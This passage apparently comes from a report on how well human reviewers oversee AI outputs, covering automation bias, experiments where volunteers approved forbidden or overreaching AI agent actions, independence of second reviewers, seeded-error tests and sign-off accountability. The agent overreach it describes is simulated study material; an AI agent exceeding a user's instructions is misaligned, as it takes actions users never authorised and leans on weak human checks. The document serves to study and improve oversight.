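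The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled someone. But a person who estimates the same image twice will sometimes cross the line without any advice, and the design can't separate those changes from the AI's influence. The finding about larger mistakes is also tentative because it rests on 19 cases on each side. A countdown differs from a long queue, which tires people over hours.

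### Where review worked better

Human review did much better in some experiments where reviewers could check the AI against something else. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Each requirement was a narrow question, and an AI assistant cited the evidence needed to answer it. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy improved by 6% and they worked over 25% faster.

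*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment that varied only what the reviewer could see. Eighty volunteers decided whether an AI agent could go ahead with 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
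| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the full log approved 33% of the forbidden actions, against 55% for those who saw only a short description, but they took more than twice as long. People who saw the same facts linked to their consequence still approved 24%, and decided slightly faster. That further drop is uncertain because its statistical range includes zero. People with fuller screens also refused a few more legitimate actions. Half the requests in this test were forbidden, and people who see one bad request in a hundred would probably do worse.

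*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that writing permission rules in advance did not help people stop an agent from overreaching. Its 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and 60% of the overreaching actions went through. This group had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", and then said yes when the agent asked. Perhaps people feel that a request has already passed a check when it arrives under a rule they wrote themselves.

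### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a well-known case against relying on human reviewers. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, which the evidence showed people cannot do reliably. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility for them to frontline staff.

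Green proposed shifting the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

The later experiments mostly support Green's reading of the evidence. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not correct a biased system, and expert pathologists took on some of an AI's mistakes. But the experiments with court filings and agent approvals show that reviewers' ability to oversee AI depends on the task and the screen, and that some reviewers do well when they have evidence in front of them. These results weaken the general case against human review. They also support Green's remedy, because only a test can show whether an agency's review works.

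The remedy also has drawbacks. An agency can't gather good evidence on reviewers before it has run the system, so it would need a pilot in which the outputs aren't acted on. It also has to compare the results with what happens without AI, since people discriminate too. And a public review that takes months would delay useful systems along with bad ones.

### Adding a second reviewer

Organisations often respond to weak review by adding another person. In the gun-alert example, where five of 1,000 alerts are real, one reviewer who passes 95% of real alerts and 2% of false ones releases about 25 alerts, of which 19% are real. If a second reviewer, equally good and fully independent, must also approve each alert, about 90% of real alerts get through (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.04% of false ones do (0.02 × 0.02).

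| Who decides | Real alerts released | False alerts released | Share that are real | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 4.51 | 0.4 | 92% | 10% |
| The same, but the second defers one time in ten | 4.54 | 2.3 | 66% | 9% |
| The same, but the second defers half the time | 4.63 | 10.1 | 31% | 7% |
| Two reviewers who see the same misleading image | 4.66 | 11.9 | 28% | 7% |
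| Two independent reviewers, either can approve | 4.99 | 39.4 | 11% | 0.25% |
| Majority of three independent reviewers | 4.96 | 1.2 | 81% | 0.7% |

Of every 1,000 alerts, the second reviewer sees only 25. She prevents 19.5 needless police responses by stopping almost all of the false alerts she sees, but she also wrongly stops 0.24 real ones, which doubles the share of real dangers missed. Her review is worthwhile unless a missed gun does more than about 82 times the harm of a false police response, which it may well do. It becomes less worthwhile as real alerts become more common. If half of the 1,000 alerts were real, she would stop about ten false ones and 24 real ones, so a flood service with good gauges should hesitate before requiring two signatures.

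The gain from a second reviewer also depends on the two reviewers judging independently, which people in the same office rarely do. If the second reviewer confirms, on trust, half of what the first passes, only 31% of released alerts are real, and more than four fifths of the improvement is lost. Even deferring one time in ten lowers the share of real alerts to 66%.

Reviewers who share the same information also tend to make the same mistakes, even when neither defers to the other. The 20 false alerts that fool the first reviewer are the ones that look most like real threats, such as a clarinet held like a rifle. In the table, the second reviewer sees the same still image and passes 60% of those, along with 98% of the real alerts that the first one passed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general rule. The chance that an error escapes both checks is the product of their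 separate error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much they fail on the same cases. Here the product is 0.04%, but the chance that both reviewers pass a false alert is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%, 30 times as high. Ghanem developed the rule for AI models that write and check software, but notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict first also loses independence.

A second reviewer should therefore see different evidence from the first, and should not see the first reviewer's decision. For an alert from a school, she could check the live camera or call the front office, where someone might know that it is a dress-up day.

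A majority of three looks best in the table, and the third person would see only the 40 or so alerts on which the others disagree, but majorities help only if each person is usually right. When Epping and colleagues combined seven judgements on the rare cancerous cells, the group missed more of them than individuals did, because more than half of the individual answers were wrong. A reviewer who sees five real alerts in 1,000 may not pass 95% of them, so a school should measure the share its reviewers pass before it relies on any row in the table.

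### Testing the reviewers

Planting known errors in the review queue is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends settling the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and changing one thing, so that nobody can later dispute that the item was wrong. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers misleading information to see whether the reviewers' input is meaningful.

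Small tests give rough answers. If Eastmere's reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The kinds of error in the test matter too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. A test seeded only with wrong numbers and false names won't show whether a reviewer notices omissions, and in a flood message a missing street may be the worst error.

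Seeding errors to test reviewers can also change how they review. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real work but varied their share of the known-answer images used to give feedback. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms. A council could seed errors at a higher rate to keep reviewers alert, but they would probably reject more items wrongly, and the catch rate might not hold once the seeding stops.

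Seeded errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own mistakes. To find out, the council can have someone independently recheck a sample of approved drafts. If reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors but 40% of the AI's own, their blind spots overlap with the AI's, and the seeded test understates their miss rate by half. Seeded alerts must also be kept from reaching the public. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies that the software must block test actions before they can have any effect, and Hawaii's missile alert, which began as a drill, shows what can happen without that safeguard.

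The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, costs nothing to collect but means little alone. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override, then

override rate = e·r + (1 − e)·w

An override rate of 2% could mean that the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer is perfect, or that the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches one error in five. A high rate can also mislead. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study constantly overrode the biased AI without removing its bias. The rate is informative only alongside an independent estimate of e. A log of the reasons for each override, which the ICO also recommends, helps show whether w is large.

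Time per decision can reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the material. For example, a run of five-second approvals of 200-word summaries is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Beyond that, slower decisions aren't reliably better. In the agent experiment, people with linked evidence decided faster than people with a plain log and did at least as well, and the court reviewers became both quicker and more accurate. A long time may only mean that the reviewer left the page open. If managers start to reward longer times, reviewers will record longer times without necessarily reviewing more carefully.

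Unaided practice, in which reviewers regularly handle some cases without the AI, shows whether they could still do the job alone and gives a baseline for comparison. A council should compare the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the reviewer is removing more good outputs than bad ones. Practice cases are often tidier than real ones, though, and a reviewer who scores well on them with full attention may be less attentive during routine work.

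Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI's answer makes it possible to tell when they defer to it, because the record shows who changed their mind and in which direction. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied questions on which an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers avoided that pattern, but they scored 25 points lower than the other group on questions the AI had right. Recording a judgement first and then showing the answer should keep more of the benefit, but reviewers who know the answer is coming may record a judgement without much thought. Eastmere could use the method on a random tenth of its neighbourhood summaries and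 leave it out of flood alerts, where it would add minutes of delay.

### Does sign-off only move the blame?

Critics of human review, Green among them, argue that its main effect is to supply someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The employer chooses the system, the caseload and the screen, but the reviewer's name goes on the decision. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can formally keep human oversight while losing the ability to scrutinise the machine.

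Defenders of sign-off argue that people take more care when they must answer for a decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task. The study is old and its participants faced no real consequences, but it suggests that accountability has to cover overall performance or accuracy. A reviewer whose manager counts cleared drafts is accountable for speed, even if they sign each draft.

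Accountability can also distort decisions. An officer who expects blame for false alarms but not for delays will hold doubtful flood alerts for too long. Omnilert's staff face the opposite pressure, to forward anything doubtful. Sign-off improves decisions only if the reviewer is accountable for both false alarms and delays.

Signatures can protect the employer and also improve review, and which effect is larger depends on the workplace. If reviewers catch few seeded errors because they have 30 seconds per draft, their signatures mostly protect their employer. If they catch most of them and aren't penalized for stopping bad outputs, the signatures are useful. A council can test the effect of individual signatures by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to sign individually and half to sign as a team, then comparing how many seeded errors each half catches.

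The sign-off record can also make it harder to shift blame unfairly. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the person signing justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. This takes more thought than a click, though people will paste in a stock phrase on a busy day. Eastmere could also record what the screen showed, how many drafts were waiting and which manager set the caseload. After a bad flood message, an investigator could then see whether the officer ignored the river gauge or never had time to open it.
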